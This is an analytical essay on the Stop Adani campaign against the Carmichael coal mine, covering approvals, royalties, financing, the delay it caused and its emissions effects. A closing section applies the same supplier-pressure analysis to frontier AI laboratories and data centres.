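In November 2018 Adani said it expected its remaining plans to be complete within "a few weeks", but on 2 May 2019 Queensland's environment department rejected the finch plan. Adani announced on billboards in Brisbane that it could start the next day.

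The federal election changed the priorities of the premier, Annastacia Palaszczuk, whose own government faced election the following year. Four days after the vote, she said she was fed up with the delays. She had her officials set deadlines. The department approved the finch plan on 31 May and the groundwater plan on 13 June, less than four weeks after the vote. Construction began that month.

The finch plan proposed clearing the land gradually so that the birds would move away, and setting aside other habitat for them. Some ecologists objected that the plan allowed cattle to graze on the protected land. The department said that Adani had added commitments since the rejection. Outsiders had trouble judging whether these were enough, because the department had not released an expert report it had commissioned on the bird. The Australian Conservation Foundation asked for the report, and Adani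 opposed its release. According to Environmental Law Australia, the state's information commissioner ruled for the foundation in December 2019, six months after the approval.

Scientists were also still uncertain about which underground layers fed the Doongmabulla Springs, and the groundwater approval deferred some of the research on this question until after digging had begun.

Adani's plans would probably have passed eventually whatever the election result, because Queensland had granted the lease in 2016 and had supported the mine for years. But the timing strongly suggests that politics sped up the approvals. The department accepted the finch plan less than a month after rejecting it, and the premier had publicly told officials when to finish.

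### Native title at the site

Adani still needed secure title to land for its workers' camp and other infrastructure. On 30 August 2019 the Queensland government extinguished native title over about 1,385 hectares of Wangan and Jagalingou country, without announcing it beforehand. Extinguishment is permanent and goes further than a mining lease, which can exist alongside some native title rights.

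The government relied on the land use agreement that the Federal Court had upheld the month before. Because of the disputed 2016 vote, opponents of the agreement could now be removed as trespassers from land they regarded as theirs. One of them, Adrian Burragubba, had also gone bankrupt over legal costs he owed Adani.

### The royalty deal

The state also helped Adani's finances. In October 2020, the month of the state election, Queensland's Labor government announced it had signed an agreement letting Adani defer its coal royalties. It did not publish the terms.

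A deferral works much like a loan. If a mine sells 10 million tonnes of coal a year at A$100 a tonne, a 7% royalty is A$70 million a year. A company that could postpone five years of payments could use up to A$350 million of public money while the mine started up. Palaszczuk had vetoed the larger NAIF loan in 2017, but her government was now offering credit in a less visible way.

IEEFA valued the royalty arrangement at A$900 million while the government was still negotiating it, and total public support for the mine at A$4.4 billion over 30 years (Bibby, in *Claims that Adani will not cost taxpayers debunked by new report*). The larger figure is a poor measure of special treatment because it includes fuel tax credits that other mining companies also receive, and a private road that Adani said did not belong in the calculation. Still, Dow's promise that the mine would need no public money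 is hard to reconcile with any deferral of royalties.

Adani may never have used the original royalty deal. Campbell cites reports that the state never put it into effect, and the mining company's accounts are consistent with those reports. The company recorded royalties of A$65 million, A$83 million and A$79 million in the years to March 2023, 2024 and 2025. These were between 6.2% and 7.4% of revenue, close to Queensland's basic rate of 7%. However, the accounts do not rule out a deferral, because a company can record a royalty when it owes the money, even if it has not yet paid.

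In April 2023 the Queensland Revenue Office alleged that Adani had underpaid royalties between July 2021 and March 2023. Adani went to court to end the investigation. In August 2025 Adani and the state, by then under a Liberal National government, announced that the litigation was over. Adani said it would spend A$50 million on works at the mine that might prepare for an expansion. Neither side disclosed how they had resolved the disputed amount.

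Campbell tried to estimate it from public figures. In the year of the highest prices, Adani reported revenue of A$886 million, and state data gave sales of 8.7 million tonnes. That implies a price of A$102 a tonne. The benchmark for Australian thermal coal averaged A$403, and Campbell took off 30% for Carmichael's lower quality, leaving A$282. Under Queensland's scale, which charges higher rates as the price rises, Adani would have owed about A$44 a tonne:

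8.68 million tonnes × A$44.13 ≈ A$383 million

Its accounts showed A$65 million, a gap of A$318 million. Adding the next two years brought Campbell's total to almost A$400 million.

The result depends heavily on the 30% discount, which came from Buckley's evidence to the Land Court in 2015. That figure was fair in ordinary times. Argus's September 2020 prices and its forecast for Carmichael's coal together imply almost exactly the same discount. But buyers paid an exceptional premium for high-energy coal after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so Carmichael's discount was probably much larger that year. A 50% discount would lower the expected price to about A$202 a tonne and the royalty to A$22 a tonne, and shrink that year's gap from A$318 million to about A$128 million.

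Campbell's revenue figures also cover years ending in March, while the sales figures cover years ending in June. Carmichael was growing quickly, so the later period probably included more coal, which would make the calculated price too low. Both problems reduce the likely underpayment, but neither fully explains a price of A$102. Campbell suspects that Adani sold coal cheaply to related companies in India, the coal's main destination that year. Fixed-price contracts could also have lowered the price, and the public data do not identify the buyers.

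Cameron Dick, who had negotiated with Adani as Labor's treasurer, told parliament that the new government had given the company a windfall of at least A$500 million (Independent Australia's *Billions in profits, silence on tax*). He knew more about the secret negotiations than any outside analyst, but he was attacking the government that had replaced his own. Without the settlement's terms, outsiders cannot tell how much Queensland gave up.

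## Judging what the campaign changed

Stop Adani failed in its main aim of preventing the mine, which has been exporting coal since the end of 2021. The campaign may still have delayed Carmichael, made it smaller or more expensive, or affected other mines. Judging these effects means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the campaign. Nobody can observe the latter, but some accounts of it are much more plausible than others.

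### The mine today

Carmichael produced a record 12.9 million tonnes of coal in the year to March 2025 and 11.4 million in the following year, according to Argus Media's *Adani raises coal output at Australia's Carmichael mine* (2026). Output in April–June 2026 was 3.1 million tonnes, 7% more than a year earlier. The mine runs at about a fifth of the 60 million tonnes a year that Adani first proposed. Market Forces claims that the mine was cut to one sixth of the proposed size, "at least in its initial phase", which is right for the first stage's nominal 10 million tonnes a year.

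That qualification matters because Bravus plans to expand. In August 2025 it said it would raise the mine's capacity from 10 million to 16 million tonnes a year over four years (Argus Media, *Bravus to expand Australia's Carmichael coal mine*, 2025). The target is about a quarter above the record year. The expansion would cost A$500 million, of which Bravus has so far committed A$50 million for workers' accommodation, support infrastructure and engineering studies.

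Adani's original approvals allow up to 60 million tonnes a year, and its railway can carry 40 million, so neither limits the mine to its present size. Lack of outside money made Adani start small, but it kept the permission to grow. Growing is also cheaper than starting:

A$500 million ÷ 6 million tonnes ≈ A$83 per tonne of extra yearly output

The first stage cost about A$200 per tonne of annual capacity, because that included building the railway. Later stages can use the same railway, so they should cost less per tonne. Campaigners who shrink a project by keeping lenders away may therefore only postpone the rest of it, unless they also get governments to lower the owner's production limit.

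The Queensland government is helping with the expansion. In exchange for the A$50 million, it agreed to honour the royalty deferral that Labor negotiated in 2020, and the treasurer, David Janetzki, said Bravus would repay the deferred royalties with interest. Neither side disclosed the amount, the interest rate or the dates. *What did Adani get for the money it gave*, an opinion piece on The Point, a site run by the Australia Institute, asked why a state would give up possible revenue for a company's vague promise to spend money on its own business. The promise is weak, since nothing made public obliges Bravus to spend the other A$450 million.

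### Losses on paper

Adani's mining company has reported a loss every year. In the year to March 2025 it had revenue of A$1.27 billion but lost money after interest and payments to related companies, according to The Guardian's *Adani promised Australia billions from its Carmichael mine* (2025). The next year was worse, with revenue of A$963.5 million and a loss of A$340.6 million, according to JawaPos (2026), an Indonesian news site relaying a later Guardian analysis. The mine sold 11.5 million tonnes that year, so it received about A$84 per tonne and lost about A$30.

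Even with a loss that large at the mine, the Adani group as a whole may still have made money, because Adani companies also own the railway, the trains and the port, and they lend the mine money. What the mine pays them is a cost in its accounts and income in theirs. In the two cases below, the sale price and the mine's result come from the real accounts. The other figures are invented to show how the group could make either a profit or a loss while the mine reports the same loss.

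| Per tonne of coal | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price | A$84 | A$84 |
| Paid to outsiders (digging, fuel, royalties) | A$65 | A$80 |
| Paid to Adani's railway and port | A$25 | A$25 |
| Interest paid to Adani companies | A$24 | A$9 |
| **Mine's reported result** | **–A$30** | **–A$30** |
| Cost to Adani of running the railway and port | A$10 | A$10 |
| **Group's result** | **+A$9** | **–A$6** |

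The group's profit or loss is the sale price minus the payment to outsiders and the cost of running the railway and port. Interest that Adani companies pay each other doesn't affect this figure. The sale price can also be misleading, because if the mine sells coal cheaply to a related company, as Campbell suspects it did in 2022–23, the buyer records the profit. Adani says it meets all its tax and royalty obligations, and The Guardian notes that nobody suggests it has broken the law.

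The port's latest accounts show how much loans within the group can affect reported profit. The port reported a loss of A$6.8 million, but related companies had charged it A$89.8 million in interest. Without that charge, it would have made a profit of about A$83 million before tax.

There is better evidence that the mine itself has had a bad year. Adani Enterprises, the listed company that owns it, reported a loss of ₹1,128 crore (roughly A$180 million) in its commercial mining business, up from ₹284 crore a year earlier. Telegraph India's *Adani Enterprises posts first loss in 17 quarters amid rising costs pressure* reports that an executive mainly blamed "constraints" on operations at Carmichael. Output in January–March 2026 was only 1.9 million tonnes. This loss is harder to dismiss than the Australian one because a parent company's consolidated accounts cancel out loans and sales between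 its subsidiaries. But Adani Ports is a separate listed company, so whatever the mine pays it for haulage and port space still counts as a cost to Adani Enterprises.

So Carmichael probably lost money for its direct owner in 2025–26. Whether it has earned the whole group a profit since 2021 is unknown.

### What the campaign cost Adani

Some of the costs that campaigners imposed have appeared already: dearer loans for the port, a security budget that grew by A$4 million, contractors who charged more and a railway company that Adani had to create. Waiting may have cost it more than any of these. If the A$2 billion that Adani had spent on the site, by Quiggin's estimate, could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, leaving it idle for three years cost

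A$2 billion × (1.05³ − 1) ≈ A$315 million

Carmichael opened shortly before coal prices reached a record, which is why The Guardian writes that Adani "couldn't have timed the project any better". But the delay did not necessarily benefit Adani. If the mine had opened three years earlier, it would have faced the low prices of 2020 but been at full output going into 2022, when the real Carmichael was still increasing production. Depending on what the earlier mine could have sold in 2022, the delay may have cost Adani well over A$315 million, or somewhat less.

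### How late the mine was

Market Forces says the campaign delayed Carmichael by "around 8 years", but doesn't show how it got that figure. Construction began in June 2019, and the first export cargo was ready 30 months later. If construction would have taken 30 months whenever it began, the length of the delay depends only on when Adani could have started without the campaign.

| Possible start without the campaign | What had happened by then | Delay to June 2019 |
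|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Adani had applied for the mine eight months earlier | 8 years |
| July 2014 | First federal approval, but no mining lease | 4 years 11 months |
| April 2016 | Queensland granted the mining lease | 3 years 2 months |
| March 2017 | Campaigners launched the Stop Adani Alliance | 2 years 3 months |

If the campaign delayed construction by eight years, as Market Forces claims, Adani would otherwise have started building three years before the federal government first approved the mine. Market Forces may have counted from one of Adani's early schedules, but such schedules are often too optimistic for large mines, and missing one does not show that protesters caused the delay.

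April 2016 is the most sensible date from which to measure the delay, because Adani could not legally mine without a lease. Counting from then probably still overstates the campaign's effect, since the plans for groundwater and the finch were unfinished until 2019. The lawsuits may have pushed the lease back by some months, which would lengthen the delay a little. The alliance's launch date is too late, because several of its members had been pressing banks since 2014.

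The mine was about three years late, partly because of the campaign. How much of the delay the campaign caused depends on why Adani had no money to build the mine in 2016.

### Other reasons for the delay and the cut

Coal prices were low when Adani most needed lenders. The benchmark price of Australian thermal coal fell from above US$120 a tonne in 2011 to about US$50 at the start of 2016. At the 30% discount that Campbell used, Carmichael's coal would have sold for about US$35 a tonne.

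The first design was also very expensive, which made it sensitive to price. Suppose that the 60 million tonne mine had earned US$16 on each tonne, the estimate that Quiggin cited for the smaller one. At the exchange rate used for that estimate, A$16.5 billion was about US$12 billion:

60 million tonnes × US$16 = US$960 million a year, or 8% of the cost

If the price then fell by US$10 a tonne:

60 million tonnes × US$6 = US$360 million a year, or 3% of the cost

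No bank would lend to a project that earned 3%. These figures are rough, but they suggest the full design would have struggled to find lenders in 2015 even if nobody had protested.

Adani's debts also gave lenders a good reason to hesitate. In 2017 Adani Enterprises owed more than its shares were worth. The lawsuits delayed the project, and the delay contributed to the loss of its two advisory banks in 2015. Whether the campaign deserves credit for that depends partly on whether the lawsuits count as part of it, because they began before the Stop Adani Alliance existed but involved many of the same people.

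Better evidence could separate these causes:

- The banks' internal credit papers would show whether they had rejected the mine on its finances before anyone considered protests.
- Adani's own financial model from 2014 or 2015 would show what coal price the first design needed.
- A set of equally expensive coal mines that nobody campaigned against would show how many lost their lenders anyway when prices fell.
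- Lenders' behaviour after prices recovered would show whether cheap coal had been the main obstacle.

Outsiders can check only how lenders behaved, and that evidence suggests the campaign had an effect. Coal prices roughly doubled during 2016 and were above US$100 again in 2018, yet no bank offered to lend. Westpac published the policy that excluded Carmichael in April 2017, well after the recovery had begun. Banks may have expected prices to fall again, and Adani still had its debts. But banks kept refusing even though the project had by then shrunk to roughly the normal size for a large mine. According to the railway builder BMD, the insurers that turned it down objected to Adani in particular, a reason unrelated to the price of coal.

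The Guardian attributes the mine's smaller size to "the lack of external funding", and says global banks worried about the economics and their reputations. It also reports that expected output had already dropped from 60 million to 40 million tonnes a year by 2015. That drop may not have been a cut, because the plan's 2.3 billion tonnes over 60 years average 38 million a year.

Without the campaign, the mine would therefore most plausibly have been larger than it is today but smaller than first proposed. In late 2017 Adani was planning a mine of about 25 million tonnes, a 388 km railway and a public loan of A$1 billion. It might well have got the loan, since the premier would have had less reason to veto it. Some banks might then have lent too, and Carmichael could have opened a year or two earlier at about twice its present size. It would probably not have reached the proposed 60 million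 tonnes, at least in its first decade.

### From tonnes of coal to emissions

The approved plan's 2.3 billion tonnes of coal came with an estimated 4.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, including emissions from the mine's own operations:

4.7 billion ÷ 2.3 billion ≈ 2.04 tonnes of emissions per tonne of coal

At its 2025–26 output, Carmichael's coal accounts for about 23 million tonnes of emissions a year. At the 60-year average output in the plan, it would have accounted for about 78 million. The smaller mine reduces annual emissions by at most the difference, 55 million tonnes, because buyers can replace some of the missing coal with coal from other mines.

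Economists use the term "market substitution" for the extent to which coal left in the ground at one mine is replaced by coal mined elsewhere and burnt. If the rate is 50%, other mines produce one extra tonne for every two left in the ground at Carmichael.

| Comparison with 2025–26 output | Difference before substitution | At 50% substitution | At 90% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original plan's average, 38 million tonnes of coal | 55 | 27.5 | 5.5 |
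| The late 2017 plan, about 25 million tonnes of coal | 28 | 14 | 2.8 |

(Emissions are in millions of tonnes a year.)

The choice of substitution rate changes the result by a factor of five, which is more than the choice of plan does. The rate depends on how strongly other mines and coal users react to a small rise in price:

substitution rate = response of supply ÷ (response of supply + response of demand)

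Suppose a 10% price rise makes other mines produce 10% more and users burn 10% less. The two responses are equal, so the rate is 50%. If users burn only about 1% less, the rate is 90%.

Neither rate was measured for Carmichael, and there are reasons to expect either. Power stations can't easily stop burning coal within a year or two, which points to a high rate, but mines already at full capacity can't quickly produce much more, which points to a lower one. Over decades, demand and supply can both change a great deal, because investors can open new mines or build solar farms instead. India offers one recent example of easy replacement. Argus Media reports that its thermal coal imports fell by about 20% in April–June 2026 from a year earlier, and Adani has blamed its falling coal sales there on greater supplies of domestic coal.

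The saving also depends on the type of replacement coal. It is smaller than the table suggests if that coal produces more emissions for the same electricity, and larger if it produces less.

The campaign caused only part of the saving. If it caused a third of the gap between the late 2017 plan and today's mine, for example, it prevented about 5 million tonnes a year at 50% substitution, and less than 1 million at 90%. The planned expansion would reduce these amounts. Coal mined in 2040 instead of 2020 still adds to warming, so the delay helps the climate permanently only if some of the coal is never burnt. At the current rate, Carmichael would need about 200 years to mine 2.3 billion tonnes, and demand for thermal coal seems very unlikely to last that long.

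### Whether losing lenders shrinks an industry

Researchers have studied the same question for whole industries, and their results look contradictory at first.

In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) found that these policies had large effects on coal. They collected 126 policy statements that 82 banks made between 2014 and 2021, and scored each policy from 0 to 1 according to how many kinds of coal finance it banned. Barclays scored 0.93, while the Japanese bank MUFG scored 0.14 because it ruled out little except new power stations and one type of mining. They matched these scores to the loans and bonds of 486 coal companies, which produce about three-quarters of the world's coal.

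A simple comparison would have been misleading, because a bank might adopt a strict policy when its coal clients are already borrowing less. The study therefore measured each company's exposure using the banks it had borrowed from in 2009–13, before the policies existed:

exposure = sum over banks of (share of past borrowing × strength of the bank's policy)

A miner that had borrowed half its money from MUFG and half from Barclays would have an exposure of 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.93 ≈ 0.54 once both policies were fully in force. The study then compared companies of similar size in the same country that happened to have used different banks.

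An increase in exposure of one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, reduced a company's new debt by about 20% a year. The effect was strongest for miners, small companies and companies that dealt almost entirely in coal. The researchers did not detect exposed companies making up the difference by borrowing from banks without policies or by selling shares. After 2015, the same increase in exposure also made a coal-fired power station 41% more likely to close in any given year.

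*Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* uses detailed records for power stations but not for mines, so it shows that miners exposed to the policies borrowed less, but not that they dug less coal. Its data end in 2021, before private credit funds refinanced Adani's port. The draft put the emissions avoided at one gigaton (a billion tonnes) and suggested halving its estimates to allow for the power stations that replaced the closed ones. The abstract of the published version gives 0.62 gigatons.

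Other studies found that companies had little trouble replacing their banks. In Operation Choke Point, the US Department of Justice pressed some banks to drop clients in industries it considered prone to fraud. Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Defunding Controversial Industries*, used bank supervisors' confidential loan records to follow the affected companies. The banks cut their lending, but most of the companies replaced all of it at other banks. An earlier version of the paper also found that the new loans had similar terms and that the companies' performance and investment did not change. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) found no meaningful change after banks restricted lending to companies that mine coal by removing mountaintops. According to Green and Vallee, those banks seem not to have followed their own policies.

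The number of banks that leave probably explains much of the difference. Choke Point put pressure on a limited group of banks, so a company could switch to another bank. The banks that adopted coal policies had been supplying about 60% of the coal industry's debt. According to a summary by the University of Rochester, where one of the Choke Point researchers works, the researchers think such restrictions fail unless they are broad and coordinated. Campaigners who collect promises from one bank after another may therefore see almost no effect for years, then a large one when few willing lenders remain.

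*Divestment may burst the carbon bubble* (Ewers, Donges and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in a computer simulation of investors who copy one another's beliefs about climate policy. When ethical investors sold their shares in a fossil fuel company, others at first bought them, and the share price hardly moved. Once too few buyers remained, the price collapsed. In some runs, ethical investors making up only 10–20% of the market were enough to trigger the collapse. The model shows that such a tipping point is possible, but it is poor evidence about Adani because it assumes a constant price for fossil fuels and a company that depends on the stock market, whereas a rich family backed Carmichael.

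Green and Vallee point out that exit policies should least affect companies that can fund projects from their own earnings, and Carmichael fits that prediction well. A small miner with no other business would probably have given up after losing so many banks, but Adani built the part of the mine it could afford.

### The rest of the Galilee Basin

Supporters and opponents both expected Carmichael to lead to other mines in the basin, but no other company has opened one. If the campaign prevented those mines, it achieved more by doing so than it did at Carmichael itself.

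The Alpha project suggests another explanation. Its owners, the Indian conglomerate GVK and the Australian company Hancock, obtained federal approval in 2012, two years before Adani did and well before most banks had any policy on coal. They also needed to build a railway of about 500 km to reach the port, but never started. Falling coal prices and the cost of the railway could evidently stop a Galilee mine with little help from campaigners.

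In November 2022 the Land Court of Queensland recommended against Waratah Coal's mine, partly because of its emissions and their effect on human rights, and the state refused its environmental authority the following year. The objectors included Youth Verdict, a group of young Queenslanders, who relied on a state human rights law that did not exist when the court considered Carmichael. Stop Adani may have helped make the public more willing to support such a case, but the court's recommendation and the state's refusal stopped the mine.

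The campaign's best claim is that it restricted finance for other mines in the basin. The French banks' letters of 2015 and Westpac's policy of 2017 ruled out funding across the whole basin, which would have made it hard for a company without Adani's resources to revive an old project. Nobody did so in 2022, even though coal prices were at a record high and Adani's new railway had spare capacity. This may be because lenders had closed the basin to newcomers, but a simpler explanation is that investors did not expect the high prices to last for the years it takes to build a mine.

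### Whether the banks' policies have lasted

Many of the policies were meant to tighten over time. Barclays' policy, for example, rules out lending to companies that earn more than a set share of their revenue from thermal coal: 50% from 2020, 30% from 2025 and 10% from 2030. Green and Vallee found that banks' policies generally grew stronger up to 2021. They quote Whitehaven Coal's finance chief, who said in 2020 that the company's banking relationships were strong. By 2023 he was saying it was "increasingly difficult" for a coal producer to attract outside funding.

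Some institutions have since loosened their policies. At the end of 2023 Bank of America replaced its ban on financing new thermal coal mines with a closer review of each case, and Lloyd's gave its insurers more freedom in 2025. Neither change is known to have brought Carmichael a lender or insurer, but both show that an institution can easily reverse a voluntary policy.

Carmichael's expansion could test the remaining policies, because some cover expansions as well as new mines. Barclays bans project finance for both, but Adani may never need to ask for it. Adani Enterprises had gross debt of ₹97,294 crore (about A$15 billion) in September 2026, according to Mint's *Adani Enterprises returns to profit as revenue jumps 75%*, so borrowing another A$500 million would add only about 3%. American prosecutors dropped their criminal charges against Gautam Adani in May 2026, which should make banks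 more comfortable lending to the group, even if they still refuse to lend to the mine.

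## Applying the method to the partners of AI laboratories

A frontier AI laboratory is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like a mine, it relies on enablers, though mostly different ones, because it needs chips, computing and electricity as well as money. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most about its suppliers because it had to issue a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also rents most of its computing. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX) own much of theirs, so campaigners have fewer outside companies to press.

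### What a laboratory needs

The judgements in the last two columns are rough.

| What it needs | Main suppliers in late 2026 | How easily it could replace one | What a supplier would lose by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Hardly at all | Much of its growth |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD | Slowly, because software has to change too | Some of its biggest customers |
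| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Oracle, CoreWeave, Nscale, Lambda | One at a time, slowly while capacity is short | Billions of dollars a year |
| Data centres and their builders | Related Digital, QTS, CyrusOne and many others | Easily, at another site | A large contract |
| Electricity | Local utilities, gas turbines on site | Poorly at one site, better elsewhere | A very large customer |
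| Loans | Big American and Japanese banks, private credit funds | Easily, at a higher price | Fees and interest |
| Share capital | The public, and several of the suppliers above | Very easily | Any rise in the shares |
| Insurance | Many insurers, mostly undisclosed | Easily for buildings, less so for liability | A modest premium |
| Outside evaluation | METR, the UK's AI Security Institute | It can release models without them | Access and influence |
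| Customers | Businesses, governments, the public | Easily while demand is growing | A tool that rivals also sell |

TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that its dependence on TSMC was a significant vulnerability. No lender, insurer or builder at Carmichael was nearly as hard to replace. But TSMC is a poor target by the other three tests, because AI has driven its recent growth, the public buys nothing from it directly, and it accepts orders long in advance. It also sells to chip designers such as Nvidia, not to laboratories. The designers sell the chips to cloud companies, which rent them to several laboratories at once. To cut off one laboratory, TSMC would need the cooperation of both the designers and the cloud companies.

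The replacement formula shows how far a campaign would have to go. If n companies could do a job, the chance that all of them refuse reaches 50% when the chance that each is willing falls to

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/n)

| Supply | Rough number of companies able to provide it | Willingness at which a laboratory has an even chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Making the most advanced chips | 1 | 50% |
| Designing AI chips | 4 | 16% |
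| Renting out computing on a large scale | 8 | 8% |
| Lending to a data centre that needs three lenders | 50 | 5% |

In the first three rows, the real figure is probably close to 100%. Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported in October. Within a month, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon had bought shares in its US$26 billion private sale, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Suppliers that invested after reading that warning are unlikely to refuse to serve the company over safety.

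### Suppliers that are also shareholders and competitors

Anthropic has promised to spend at least US$475 billion on cloud computing, much of it regardless of how much it uses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that leases on chips could bring its total commitments to US$750 billion. The main cloud agreements below come from the Hindustan Times and from the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*:

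- SpaceXAI, up to US$120.5 billion, ending in 2029
- Google, US$111 billion
- Amazon, at least US$110 billion by April 2036
- Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies, up to US$86 billion between them by 2034
- Microsoft, US$31 billion

No supplier has much more than a quarter of the total, but some matter more than others in the next few years. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about US$3.1 billion a month from December 2026, or US$37 billion a year. Its minimum commitment to Amazon averages US$11 billion a year. Judged by spending, SpaceXAI's departure would hurt Anthropic more than any other supplier's before 2029.

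SpaceXAI also looks like a good target on the fifth test, which concerns signed contracts. In May 2026 either side could leave the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. The two companies have since amended some terms, possibly including the exit clause. But SpaceXAI would give up a very large income by leaving. And because it makes a competing model, Grok, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had left over safety concerns or because it wanted the chips for itself.

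Most of the big cloud companies likewise sell computing to Anthropic, own shares in it and offer models of their own. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. Leaked accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at US$13.07 billion and its costs at US$34 billion, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft. Microsoft would therefore lose as both a supplier and a shareholder by leaving OpenAI, whereas Westpac had no comparable stake in Carmichael.

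Owning shares gives these companies little control over Anthropic. Google and Amazon hold shares without votes, and the founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi. Campaigners could buy shares and ask questions at an annual meeting, as Galilee Blockade did at Downer, and the publicity might be useful, but they could not win an ordinary vote that the founders opposed.

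### A laboratory that can already pay for itself

Lenders had power over the Carmichael mine until Adani used its own money, and Anthropic already has plenty of its own. In June 2026 it held US$131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to build eight data-centre campuses at US$16 billion each. It then went public at US$83 a share. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, puts the proceeds at US$81.3 billion, plus up to US$12.2 billion if the banks running the sale bought extra shares. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares, so Anthropic's own proceeds were closer to US$79 billion.

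The biggest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are richer still. Together they expected to spend about US$700 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* by the Chinese financial journalist 董. They borrow heavily too, but could pay for many data centres from their ordinary earnings if banks refused to help.

Anthropic's weakness is the size of its commitments, which come to more than five times the cash it held in June. It can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing, so its customers are a more promising target than its lenders.

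### Customers, insurers and evaluators

Roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Kahn reports that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, although Anthropic has been offering discounts to those that commit for several years. Its third-quarter revenue was US$16.96 billion, an annual rate of about US$68 billion. If customers providing a tenth of that revenue left, Anthropic would lose US$6.8 billion a year and still owe SpaceXAI its US$37 billion.

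That makes businesses good targets on the fifth test, and a bank or retailer that uses Claude has customers of its own to worry about. But a laboratory has so many business customers that it doesn't need any particular one, and when computing is scarce it can sell the capacity one company gives up to another that is waiting. Campaigners would need to persuade enough customers to reduce total demand.

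Insurers have less to lose than cloud companies because AI is a small part of their business. A laboratory and its landlords need two kinds of cover. Construction, property and lost-income policies protect a data centre, much as they protect a mine. Liability policies would pay people whom a model harms, and nobody has much experience of pricing them. Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over such harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A coalition of advocacy groups is already suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

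Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurers feared losses that they could not predict and that might reach thousands of clients at once. No campaign had asked them to act. The exclusions affect companies that use AI more directly than they affect the laboratories. A law firm whose insurer won't pay for a chatbot's mistakes may ask the chatbot's maker to cover the cost, or may buy less of the maker's service.

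Campaigners could do more with building insurance. Lenders check a data centre's cover before they lend, and a campus worth US$16 billion is too large for one insurer. The developer needs several, as at Carmichael, so losing a few could leave a gap in its cover. *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble* (Hoffman, 2026) describes data-centre finance as a patchwork of loans, insurance policies and staged payments in which one failure can expose everybody else to losses. No insurer appears to have refused to cover a data centre because it objected to what the tenant was building.

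Outside evaluators are in the opposite position to TSMC. METR, an American non-profit, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body, test models for dangerous abilities. They earn little or nothing from the laboratories and care more about safety than any other partner, but a laboratory can release a model without them. If METR left in protest, the main result would be one fewer independent check. Its departure would hurt the laboratory commercially only if customers, insurers or governments insisted on seeing METR's results.

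Employees may have more power than most of the companies in the table, though they are not enablers in the sense used for Carmichael. In September 2026 Anthropic had about 5,300 staff and annual revenue of US$6.6 million per employee. Aurecon and GHD worried about graduates who disliked coal. A laboratory has more reason to worry, because its best researchers can move to a competitor within weeks.

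### One data centre as the equivalent of one mine

A laboratory has no single site that campaigners can stop, but a data centre does. It has a developer, a tenant, lenders, insurers, builders and a connection to the grid, and it needs permission from local officials. These are some of the projects that residents have opposed:

| Project | Companies behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan, US$16 billion | Related Digital is building it for Oracle, with Bank of America as an adviser | Construction began despite local opposition |
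| Prince William Digital Gateway, Virginia | QTS, which Blackstone owns | Terminated |
| El Paso, Texas | Meta and a partner, with JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley managing the bond sale | The partner's bond sale raised US$12.3 billion |
| Sangamon County, Illinois, US$500 million | CyrusOne, with Morgan Stanley among its lenders | CyrusOne says it has financing |
| SpaceXAI's turbines near Memphis | SpaceXAI | Opponents asked a court in May 2026 to shut them down |

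Most of these details come from *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (2026), a Reuters report in Idaho Business Review. The Virginia project is the clearest success for its opponents, but banks played no part in that success because QTS never approached them for a loan. In Saline, residents voted against the data centre and construction began weeks later, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

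CyrusOne borrows through a US$9.7 billion facility that covers its business generally, so campaigners can't ask its banks to refuse a loan for its Sangamon County project, as Stop Adani asked banks to refuse one for Carmichael. But CyrusOne can spend part of that money on new construction only when it has every permit and lease. Residents who block a permit therefore also block that part of the loan, without having to persuade a bank.

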